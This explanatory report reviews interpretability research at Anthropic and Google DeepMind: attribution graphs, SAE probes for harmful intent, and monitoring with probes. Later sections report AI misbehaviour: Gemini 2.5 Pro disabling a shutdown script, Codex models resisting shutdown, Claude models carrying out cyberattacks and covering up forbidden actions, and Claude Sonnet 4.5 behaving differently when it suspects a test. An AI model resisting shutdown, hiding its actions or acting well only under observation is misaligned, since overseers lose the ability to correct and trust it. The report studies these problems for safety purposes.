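Here $x_\ell$ is the model's running list of numbers that enters the transcoder at layer $\ell$. The encoder $E_\ell$ converts it into the activities $u_\ell$ of that layer's units, and JumpReLU sets every activity below a threshold to zero. The decoders $D_{k \to \ell}$ turn the activities into an estimate $\hat{m}_\ell$ of the perceptron's output $m_\ell$. The sum covers all layers up to $\ell$ because each unit can contribute to the estimates for its own layer and every later one.

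Transcoders that write across layers make the resulting diagrams shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which every step was another Copenhagen unit. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into units in the first layer, but this hid the way Copenhagen and Denmark units kept reinforcing each other in the longer version. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the same reinforcement happens in Haiku.

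The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers label these units much as they would an autoencoder's latents, and also check which output words each unit promotes. They sometimes start from an automatic label but generally found human labels more reliable.

The replacement makes errors, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add the difference between the real and estimated outputs back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which govern how much information moves between each pair of tokens. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that both arrive at the output in the same way.

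With attention fixed, the input to each unit is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. Unit $s$ contributes to unit $t$ the amount

$$A_{s \to t} = u_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $u_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. To take invented numbers, a unit that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 5 from Texas units, 3 from units about capitals and 1 directly from Dallas units, for a total input of 9. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explained.

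The remaining graph can still contain hundreds of nodes. The researchers group the important ones by hand, for instance by combining several units about Texas into one box. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, arrows run from "Dallas" to "Texas", from "capital" to "say a capital", and from there to "say Austin". Other arrows run directly from Dallas units to Austin units. This suggests that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

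### Swapping Texas for California

Since the diagram describes the replacement model, the team treats it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tests it by intervening on Haiku itself. The researchers first suppressed one group at a time by setting its units to a negative multiple of their original values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the Texas units became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" made "say a capital" less active but hardly changed the Texas units. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

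The researchers then tried to change the answer to a specific new one. They made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of California units where the first graph had Texas units. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, although they required a stronger intervention when the substitute was not an American state.

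The swap is the stronger evidence, because many disruptions to a computation would stop it from producing "Austin", but few would make it produce "Sacramento" instead. On its own, the swap could still be explained by a simple association between California and Sacramento, with no separate step for capitals. The first round of experiments makes that less likely, because the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed "say a capital".

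Anthropic's researchers tested the rhyme plan in a similar way. When they suppressed the "rabbit" units, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also tried to make the line end in "green", using a unit from another poem and applying the same change at each token in turn. The change affected the final word only when they applied it at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. The other tokens serve as a control, because a change that merely disrupted the model should have had some effect there too.

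Lindsey and colleagues report that they fixed the labels and groupings before measuring the effects of an intervention, so they could not rename a group to suit the result. They also tried to choose each case study before running its validation experiments, so that the outcome would not determine which cases they studied.

The team also warns that some of its checks cannot fail. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. If two units both lie before that layer, the effect of one on the other always matches the direct effect in the graph, whatever Haiku would otherwise have done. Effects on later layers and on the model's final output can disagree with the graph, and the team regards the effects on the output as its most important evidence.

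Despite these safeguards, the researchers have some freedom in choosing where to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues say that they usually try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They typically change whole groups of units and check only whether other groups become more or less active. They also hold attention patterns fixed, so the results leave out any effect the intervention would have had by changing those patterns. They call this degree of validation "very coarse". Searching for the best layer makes a large effect easier to find, so the sizes of the effects deserve less weight than their pattern, such as which groups respond and which new word the model produces.

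### The other three quarters

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are success cases and undoubtedly a biased sample. Even in these, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect but cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

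This kind of selection need not invalidate an existence proof. If the evidence that Claude planned the rhyme in the "rabbit" couplet is sound, it remains sound however many other prompts failed to produce similar evidence. But it doesn't show that Claude generally plans its rhymes. The researchers found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model doesn't always plan or the replacement model lacks units for some of the planned words.

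Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the replacement models work. In a demanding test, they ran one without any corrections and checked whether its top choice for the next token matched the original's. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units and matched the original 50 percent of the time, excluding the easiest cases, in which the original was at least 80 percent confident. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. Haiku's replacement had a higher error, 21.7 percent, even with 30 million units.

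The researchers also checked whether the graphs predict the results of interventions. For pairs of units, they compared the first unit's influence on the second in the graph with the measured effect of deleting the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pairs identically. Predictions about the whole network were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. A long chain of arrows is therefore less trustworthy than a single arrow, and testing each step with a separate intervention matters more as the chain gets longer.

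Some of the method's failures have a clear cause. When the researchers asked Haiku for the year in which the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a unit for the token after "(B)" was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that part of the computation ran through attention, which the method takes as given. On a garbled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see the refusal but could not trace its origin.

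The team learned from arithmetic that labels can be wrong even when the graph is good. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so the researchers could plot a unit's activity on every one and see exactly what it responds to. These plots, the closest they had to an answer key, showed that they had made many mistakes when they labelled units from example texts alone. For example, they had labelled a unit "the sum ends in 5" when it was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They wonder how much worse the problem must be for dozens of slightly different units about refusal, for which no such plot exists.

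Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the units for the final 6, it confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the units for the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The second experiment showed that the neat explanation suggested by the first was partly wrong, whereas in the tanh episode it was inspection that had corrected the metrics.

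Lindsey and colleagues write that simpler tools than theirs, such as linear probes, may be enough to test a hypothesis once somebody has one. They expect coming up with the hypothesis to be the harder part, increasingly so as models become more capable. When a graph works, an experienced reader can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and have the overall picture in an hour or two. Lindsey and colleagues give a "subjective answer" of yes to whether the method revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they did not register predictions beforehand or run a blind comparison. They believe that a method is best judged by discoveries of this kind, as the microscope was.

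This is a reasonable standard for finding things, but not for showing that something is absent. If an attribution graph showed no sign of deception, that would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because the method might well have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues make this point, and call the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model is safe.

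### Wrong answers under harm pressure

A later study filled some of the gap around attention, using a whole dataset instead of a few prompts. Purvi Goel and three colleagues published it in the November 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of short reports. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They call this effect harm pressure.

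With two options, 48.1 percent is about what guessing would produce. A model that reliably withheld the right answer from dangerous users would score close to zero. The score fits a disrupted process better than a consistent strategy of deception, and the team attributed it to interference.

The first of the researchers' three explanations was that a harmful context changes which answer the model treats as true. But in harmful contexts, a unit that is normally active on the correct option was still more active on that option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases. If the unit's label is accurate, the model could still mostly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

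The second explanation was that the model selects the right answer as usual and a later layer flips it. Selection happens in attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier tokens. A head computes a "query" at the current token and a "key" at each earlier one, and takes more information from tokens whose keys better match the query. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a query for "an answer is needed here" matches a key for "correct answer", and the head brings the right letter forward. Under harm pressure, the heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error was already present before a later layer could have flipped the answer.

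This left the third possibility, that units related to refusal interfere with the heads. The one that stood out is active in ordinary text when the model detects a harmful request and offers a safer alternative, so the team named it "refuse-and-redirect". Suppressing this unit alone restored accuracy to 93 percent. It was enough to suppress it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

Refuse-and-redirect had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" units, although the obvious guess was that it worked directly against them. It interacted instead with keys for harmful phrases and lowered the attention to those tokens. To judge the strength of this effect, the researchers calculated the interaction for 1,000 random pairs of units and found that this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. Academic researchers ask for this kind of baseline, and here the team used it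 to choose between two plausible explanations.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| Harmful statement added | 48.1% |
| Refuse-and-redirect suppressed | 93% |
| Harm detection increased on the wrong option | 81% |
| Harm detection reduced on the right option | No consistent recovery |

The last row fits the explanation poorly. If the heads avoid the correct option because it looks harmful, making it look less harmful should help the model choose it. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm through many units across many layers, so suppressing one changes little. They also found that refuse-and-redirect interacts with parts of the activations that their units don't capture. They left the asymmetry unexplained.

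The evidence that refuse-and-redirect contributes to the wrong answers is still strong, because a narrow intervention reversed most of a large effect over more than a hundred questions. How it contributes is less certain. Goel and colleagues also identified the unit and tested it on the same questions, and they don't describe suppressing randomly chosen units by the same amount for comparison. Elazar and colleagues ran that kind of control with directions in BERT. Goel and colleagues report hints of a similar mechanism when users list medical symptoms or ask for help with fraud. Before its training as an assistant, the model showed no harm pressure and answered every question correctly, so the behaviour appeared during that training. They don't know whether the mechanism did too.

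### What outsiders can check

Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these updates like those of a colleague talking "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", not like a mature paper. The harm pressure study therefore has a lower official status than many of the case studies, although it is more systematic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still carried the same notice in October. Publishing in this form makes small or unfinished results public instead of leaving them in private messages, an advantage that Lan and colleagues would recognise.

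The team's longer papers also appear on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the March 2025 case studies, Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people who reviewed an early version, including Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the critical survey of probing, and Neel Nanda and Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind. Informed critics therefore saw the work before publication, but readers can't see what they objected to. Readers can inspect individual units in interactive versions of the graphs and judge for themselves whether a label or grouping makes sense.

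Other researchers can try the method on their own models. Ameisen and colleagues published instructions for training the transcoders and code for the graph interface. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lets visitors make attribution graphs for small open models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its guide includes a repeat of the Dallas experiment, in which adding a California unit changes the output to Sacramento. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own independent attempt. Its best transcoder reached 59 percent token accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic has continued to release tools, including code and trained versions of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues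 (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Outsiders still can't repeat the original experiments, because changing an activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku requires the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. They can't rerun the California swap on Haiku or try it on fifty other cities. They also can't train a second replacement model from a different starting point to see whether the same Texas units appear, or investigate the prompts on which the method failed. Success on Gemma shows that the method can find such a mechanism in a language model. This makes the claim about Haiku more believable but doesn't confirm it, because two models may complete the same sentence in different ways.

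### The priorities of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that its goals had changed. Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research, including on how models generalise and on describing their cognition at other levels of abstraction.

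One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems had carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to work out why, and Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

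These reasons concern what safety work now needs from interpretability, so they don't change how much confidence the Dallas and "rabbit" results deserve. A team can set aside a research programme because it is too slow for current problems, even if its findings are all correct.

Under the earlier programme, a well-supported mechanism counted as a success even if it covered one sentence and had no immediate use. Now a finding has to help someone catch or explain a problem. The case-study method still suits investigations of past incidents, because the aim is to find out what happened on one occasion. But investigators can't choose an incident for its clarity, and a method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts will often give them none.

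Monitoring is further from the old standard. A monitor has to run on every conversation, including those in which the model's activations are hard to interpret, so its users need to know how many problems it misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether a cheaper method would do as well. Some research at Anthropic already includes that last comparison. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from the company's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

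## Google DeepMind: usefulness on a task, compared with simple methods

At Google DeepMind, comparison with simpler methods became the main test of an interpretability technique in 2025. According to a 2024 progress update, the interpretability team's two main goals were then to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The researchers judged an SAE mostly by how accurately it rebuilt activations from a given number of active latents. By early 2025, they doubted that better scores on this measure were bringing them closer to anything they wanted.

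### Why test a method on a task

Smith and colleagues accepted that SAEs pick up something real, since latents show far more structure than chance would produce. Olah and Jermyn look for similar evidence. But anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia will see active latents that don't quite fit any clear explanation. Without a list of true features, nobody could say whether these were minor flaws or the whole decomposition was wrong.

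Smith and colleagues decided to judge SAEs by their usefulness, not by whether they find every true feature. A decent approximation might be enough to debug a strange failure or find out whether a model is deceiving its users, and researchers can test an approximation by what it lets them achieve. If SAEs are ever going to help with problems this hard, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them.

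The test compares the SAE with well-built simple methods on a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. Smith and colleagues would have taken it as a good sign even if the SAE had only come close to those methods, provided it worked in a clearly different way.

Testing a method on a practical task doesn't require knowing the correct decomposition of a model, and people can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a crime. It also makes failure visible. A team can nearly always lower reconstruction error a little further, so it could report progress for years with a method that never becomes useful. Comparing SAEs with simple methods matters because SAEs take a lot of compute to train. Even a correct decomposition might not be worth the effort if a method that needs much less compute does the same jobs.

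### Detecting harmful intent

For their task, the researchers chose detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, including in prompts unlike those in the training data. Other people cared about the problem, success was easy to measure, and Smith and colleagues thought it would suit SAEs. An ordinary linear probe has thousands of weights, one for every number in the activation, so it can pick up many small coincidences. If the harmful training examples happen to be slightly more formal than the harmless ones, for instance, the probe may partly learn to detect formality. A sparse probe reads only $k$ latents:

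$$s(h) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i, \qquad |S| = k$$

Here $s(h)$ is the probe's score for the activation $h$, $S$ is the chosen set of latents, and $z_i$ is the activity of latent $i$. Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. If the chosen latents represent things like danger and violence, the probe can rely little on coincidental patterns in the training data, so it should work better on new kinds of prompts.

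The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters. The probes read its activations at layer 20, where they worked most reliably. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. The labels recorded what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would refuse.

For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the researchers used other datasets, including one of harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake. They also disguised some harmful requests and changed others into harmless ones that still looked dangerous, using different alterations for training and for the OOD test. In total, they had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution, and 3,850 OOD examples.

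They scored the probes by AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(h^{+}) > s(h^{-})\big)$$

where $h^{+}$ comes from a harmful prompt and $h^{-}$ from a harmless one, and a tie counts as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two harmful prompts score 8 and 3, and two harmless ones score 5 and 1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

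The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data, where it put at most about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. With five or more latents, sparse probes came close to the linear probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on the validation data. But they were distinctly worse on the OOD prompts, where the researchers had expected any advantage of sparse probes to appear.

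Smith and colleagues worried that their first SAEs, which came from the team's 2024 Gemma Scope release, had been trained on unsuitable data. Those SAEs had learned from the chat model's activations on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. The researchers therefore trained new SAEs on conversations, and separately fine-tuned existing ones by continuing their training on conversations. Both helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

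Further variations made no clear difference, even when the researchers added the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data. They acknowledge that their setup may have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

To find out whether the SAEs were losing information, they also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. The table gives the drop in score compared with a probe on the originals:

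| Reconstruction from | Training data | Validation data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts but more than ten times as large on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept everything important.

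AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a threshold that works on familiar prompts can fail on new ones even if the ranking stays perfect. The near-perfect AUROC values show that harmful intent was easy to read from Gemma's activations, but not how many false alarms a working monitor would raise.

### What the latents showed about the data

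SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that some harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. Other latents exposed formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison.

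Cleaning the data helped both kinds of probe. Without it, the linear probe would presumably have learned to look for question marks too, and would have done worse on new prompts. Its score of 0.999 is therefore partly due to SAEs, and Smith and colleagues say that this slightly biases the comparison against them. They also suspect that they could have found the flaws without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by looking at the texts that scored highest on an ordinary linear probe.

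The episode also points to a weakness in the original prediction. A sparse probe avoids relying on coincidences only if its few latents represent the right things, but an SAE can have a good latent for question marks. If that latent separates the training examples as well as a latent for danger does, nothing in the training data favors the latent for danger. Smith and colleagues list this as one possible explanation for the poor OOD results, along with missing or badly learned latents and the possibility that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts. They guess that several of these contributed, and say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should do better in this comparison.

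### Less work on SAEs, "for the moment"

The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment". Smith and colleagues call the probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. Other groups had reported failures on other tasks around the same time, and Nanda told the researcher Sam Marks that he had changed his mind because of all this evidence together.

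Part of that evidence concerned the SAEs themselves. Some latents stay inactive on text that matches their description. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some examples it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because another latent represents snakes. Most successes that included a fair comparison involved narrow or artificial problems. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

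The Google DeepMind team expected to keep using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. They recommended that other researchers spend less time on small gains in reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. Their plans included comparing models before and after training, and studying models that write out their reasoning.

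The team continued to make the tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The two smallest sizes also came with cross-layer transcoders like those used in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

The release applied several lessons from March. Every SAE for a base model had a version fine-tuned for the chat model. Training used a method that reduces feature absorption and a penalty on latents that are active too often, a problem Smith and colleagues had also worked on. In the announcement, the team repeated that fundamental research on such tools is a lower priority, and said it hoped the community would find them useful.

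### Goals, proxy tasks and simple methods

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which draws general advice from this experience. They had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

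The Google DeepMind researchers write that they made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, and that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic paper on SAEs, they learned little about whether the method could make activations interpretable. Their SAEs achieved lower reconstruction errors, but they couldn't say what a lower error allowed anyone to do, or how low it had to be. Olah and Jermyn had also warned against trusting such numbers, and recommended looking at the data more closely. Google DeepMind responded by measuring how useful SAEs were on a task, compared with simple methods.

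Scores for readable labels can mislead in a similar way. The usual practice is to average the score over all latents, which ignores how often each one is active. In their March post, Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting a weighted average:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{\sum_i f_i q_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the readability score of latent $i$ and $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. As an invented example, take an SAE with 96,000 perfectly readable latents, each for one rare pair of words, and 4,000 unreadable ones that do all the real work. If the readable latents are each active on one token in 100,000 and the unreadable ones on every second token, the ordinary average is 0.96. The weighted average is below 0.001, because almost every latent that a reader would see on a typical text is unreadable.

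To avoid spending another year on the wrong measure, the team now begins a focused project with a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from acting differently during tests. Because the researchers can't study future models yet, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, such as suppressing a model's awareness that it is in a test. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

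A project can also start from curiosity, but with a time limit. The team usually aims for two weeks. The researchers then look for an objective task to confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, and they should extend the time only once.

Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, whom the team supervised, made a discovery of this kind while using SAEs to study why models make things up. They found latents that seemed to indicate whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering the model with these latents made it invent answers to questions it had previously declined to answer, or say "I don't know" to simple ones. Many crude changes could disrupt a model's answers in this way, but the link between these latents and refusal is more convincing because the search that found them had nothing to do with refusal.

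The Google DeepMind team wants findings confirmed in terms that do not depend on interpretability. Showing that a latent has a causal effect and that its label suggests awareness of being tested is weak evidence. The team prefers a result such as "steering with a vector made from prompts about testing makes the model blackmail people more often". By this standard, the California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a reasonable check, because anyone can see that the answer changed to "Sacramento".

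The required comparison also depends on the claim. Researchers who propose a new method must show that it beats existing ones. Those who claim to understand a behaviour must mainly make a prediction that could easily have been wrong, though the behaviour should still matter for safety. The team is therefore more open to case studies than its verdict on SAEs might suggest, and the post lists the discovery of planning inside models among the field's real successes.

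The last part of the advice is "method minimalism", which means that researchers should try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing before they build anything complicated. The team followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a computer's shutdown script, even when told not to interfere. The computer was due to shut down before the model had finished a series of maths problems.

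The researchers first read Gemini's written reasoning, in which it seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority over the maths, and the model complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations. Confusion may not explain resistance in other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which OpenAI built for programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

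In a companion piece, Google DeepMind presents investigations like this as a more realistic goal than proving that a model is safe. Interpretability is good at producing insights but poor at giving complete or precise accounts. It may be able to show whether a model did one particular bad thing out of malice or confusion, but not that the model will never misbehave. The best simple method may also change, since a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide, as Lindsey warned.

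### Steering a model that knows it is in a test

The post's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran tests that gave the model opportunities to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model took no misaligned actions on one set of 100 such prompts. But more than 80 percent of its responses included a statement that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

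The researchers made some of their steering vectors by subtracting activations for two contrasting prompts. One such prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other an AI talking with a user. They then pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction at every token:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Google DeepMind summarises the outcome as a rise in measured misalignment from 0 to roughly 8 percent. Anthropic's full results vary a good deal between vectors and tests:

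| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | 0% | 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Even on the first test, most vectors produced rates of 1 to 5 percent or had no effect on behaviour. Ten random SAE directions of the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions. This control, of the kind Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

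The 8 percent is harder to interpret. Steering may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But Anthropic also considers whether the steering weakened the model's reasoning, or whether its vectors contained something about ethics as well as testing. It thinks the second explanation is unlikely, given the content of the prompts and latents, but can't rule it out. This result can't be checked against a known answer either, because nobody knows how often the unaltered model would misbehave in situations it believed were real.

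Nanda and his colleagues use the case to support method minimalism, since a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best and years of SAE research had not produced anything better. The evidence in the system card is more mixed. Anthropic tested ten SAE latents and four vectors from pairs of prompts, but it standardised the strength of only the SAE directions, so the comparison was not controlled. In a second experiment, with longer automated conversations, one latent for fake or suspicious content and one vector from a pair of prompts stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. The researchers had also used an SAE to find that this latent became more active on the tests during training.

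In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) considers SAEs very good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than linear probes and steering vectors once a researcher knows which concept to look for. The results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this view. Simple steering was at least as good for changing the behaviour, and the SAE helped people see what had changed inside the model.

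### When a proxy drifts from its goal

A team that judges its work by a proxy task may get better at the task without getting closer to its goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people make it a target. Google DeepMind itself raises this objection. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

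The team replies that researchers should regularly look for flaws in their own proxies. This means asking what success on the task could hide, trying the method on different data, and changing the task when it no longer tracks the North Star. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers thinking of the failures that matter. The North Star usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so no measurement can confirm that a proxy still tracks it.

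One reader of the post gave the example of getting a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer. This currently works on some models and often beats more elaborate methods. More capable models may learn to recognise the trick, in which case its success today would be weak evidence that it will keep working. The reader suggested testing methods on models deliberately taught to expect it. Nanda replied that he much prefers problems that arise in real models, when a good one is available, because they are more realistic.

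Optimisation could easily have gone wrong in the Sonnet 4.5 study. If Anthropic's researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that causes bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind notes that Lindsey, whose team did the work, is wary of focusing on tasks too early and uses them mainly as a final check. The study began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, so the best-known success of the pragmatic approach came from curiosity. However, Nanda and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team has early access to new models, where there is usually something interesting to find.

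A related objection is that demanding quick, visible results discourages the open-ended research behind many great discoveries. Another reader remarked that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to continue basic research, though its members disagree about how much to do. But the team believes that researchers already do more basic research than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

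The team's work on harmful prompts shows that a proxy can miss a serious problem. Smith and colleagues (2025) avoided long disguises because these slowed the experiments down. Less than a year later, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) were building monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

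Many probes average their scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so they can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a probe flags any prompt with an average score above zero, and 50 harmful tokens score 10 each while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.9 and the probe misses the same request. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that instead use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, and these did better on long prompts.

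To measure what AUROC leaves out, they also fixed each probe's cut-off on one set of data and tested it on others, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, with extra weight on false alarms for ordinary users. For comparison, they prompted full language models to do the same task. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe passed its least certain 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

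Google has since put probes based on this work into the public version of Gemini. They meet the team's standard well, but they are not interpretability by the team's own definitions, because they detect dangerous requests without explaining how Gemini works. Attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through also still succeed nearly as often as before.

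## What a defeat by a simpler method shows

If a linear probe detects harmful intent better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), anyone who wants a detector should use the probe. It is harder to say whether the result also shows that the SAE failed to find the model's concepts. Sam Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued publicly about this in 2025.

### Marks and Nanda on the harmful-intent experiment

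In the experiment under discussion, sparse probes, which read only a few SAE latents, did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The Google DeepMind researchers thought that a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better. Marks disagreed, saying that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations into exactly the right concepts. For example, a perfect SAE might have separate latents for thirty kinds of crime. A probe that reads five of them would miss most crimes, while a linear probe could use all thirty. He thought the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

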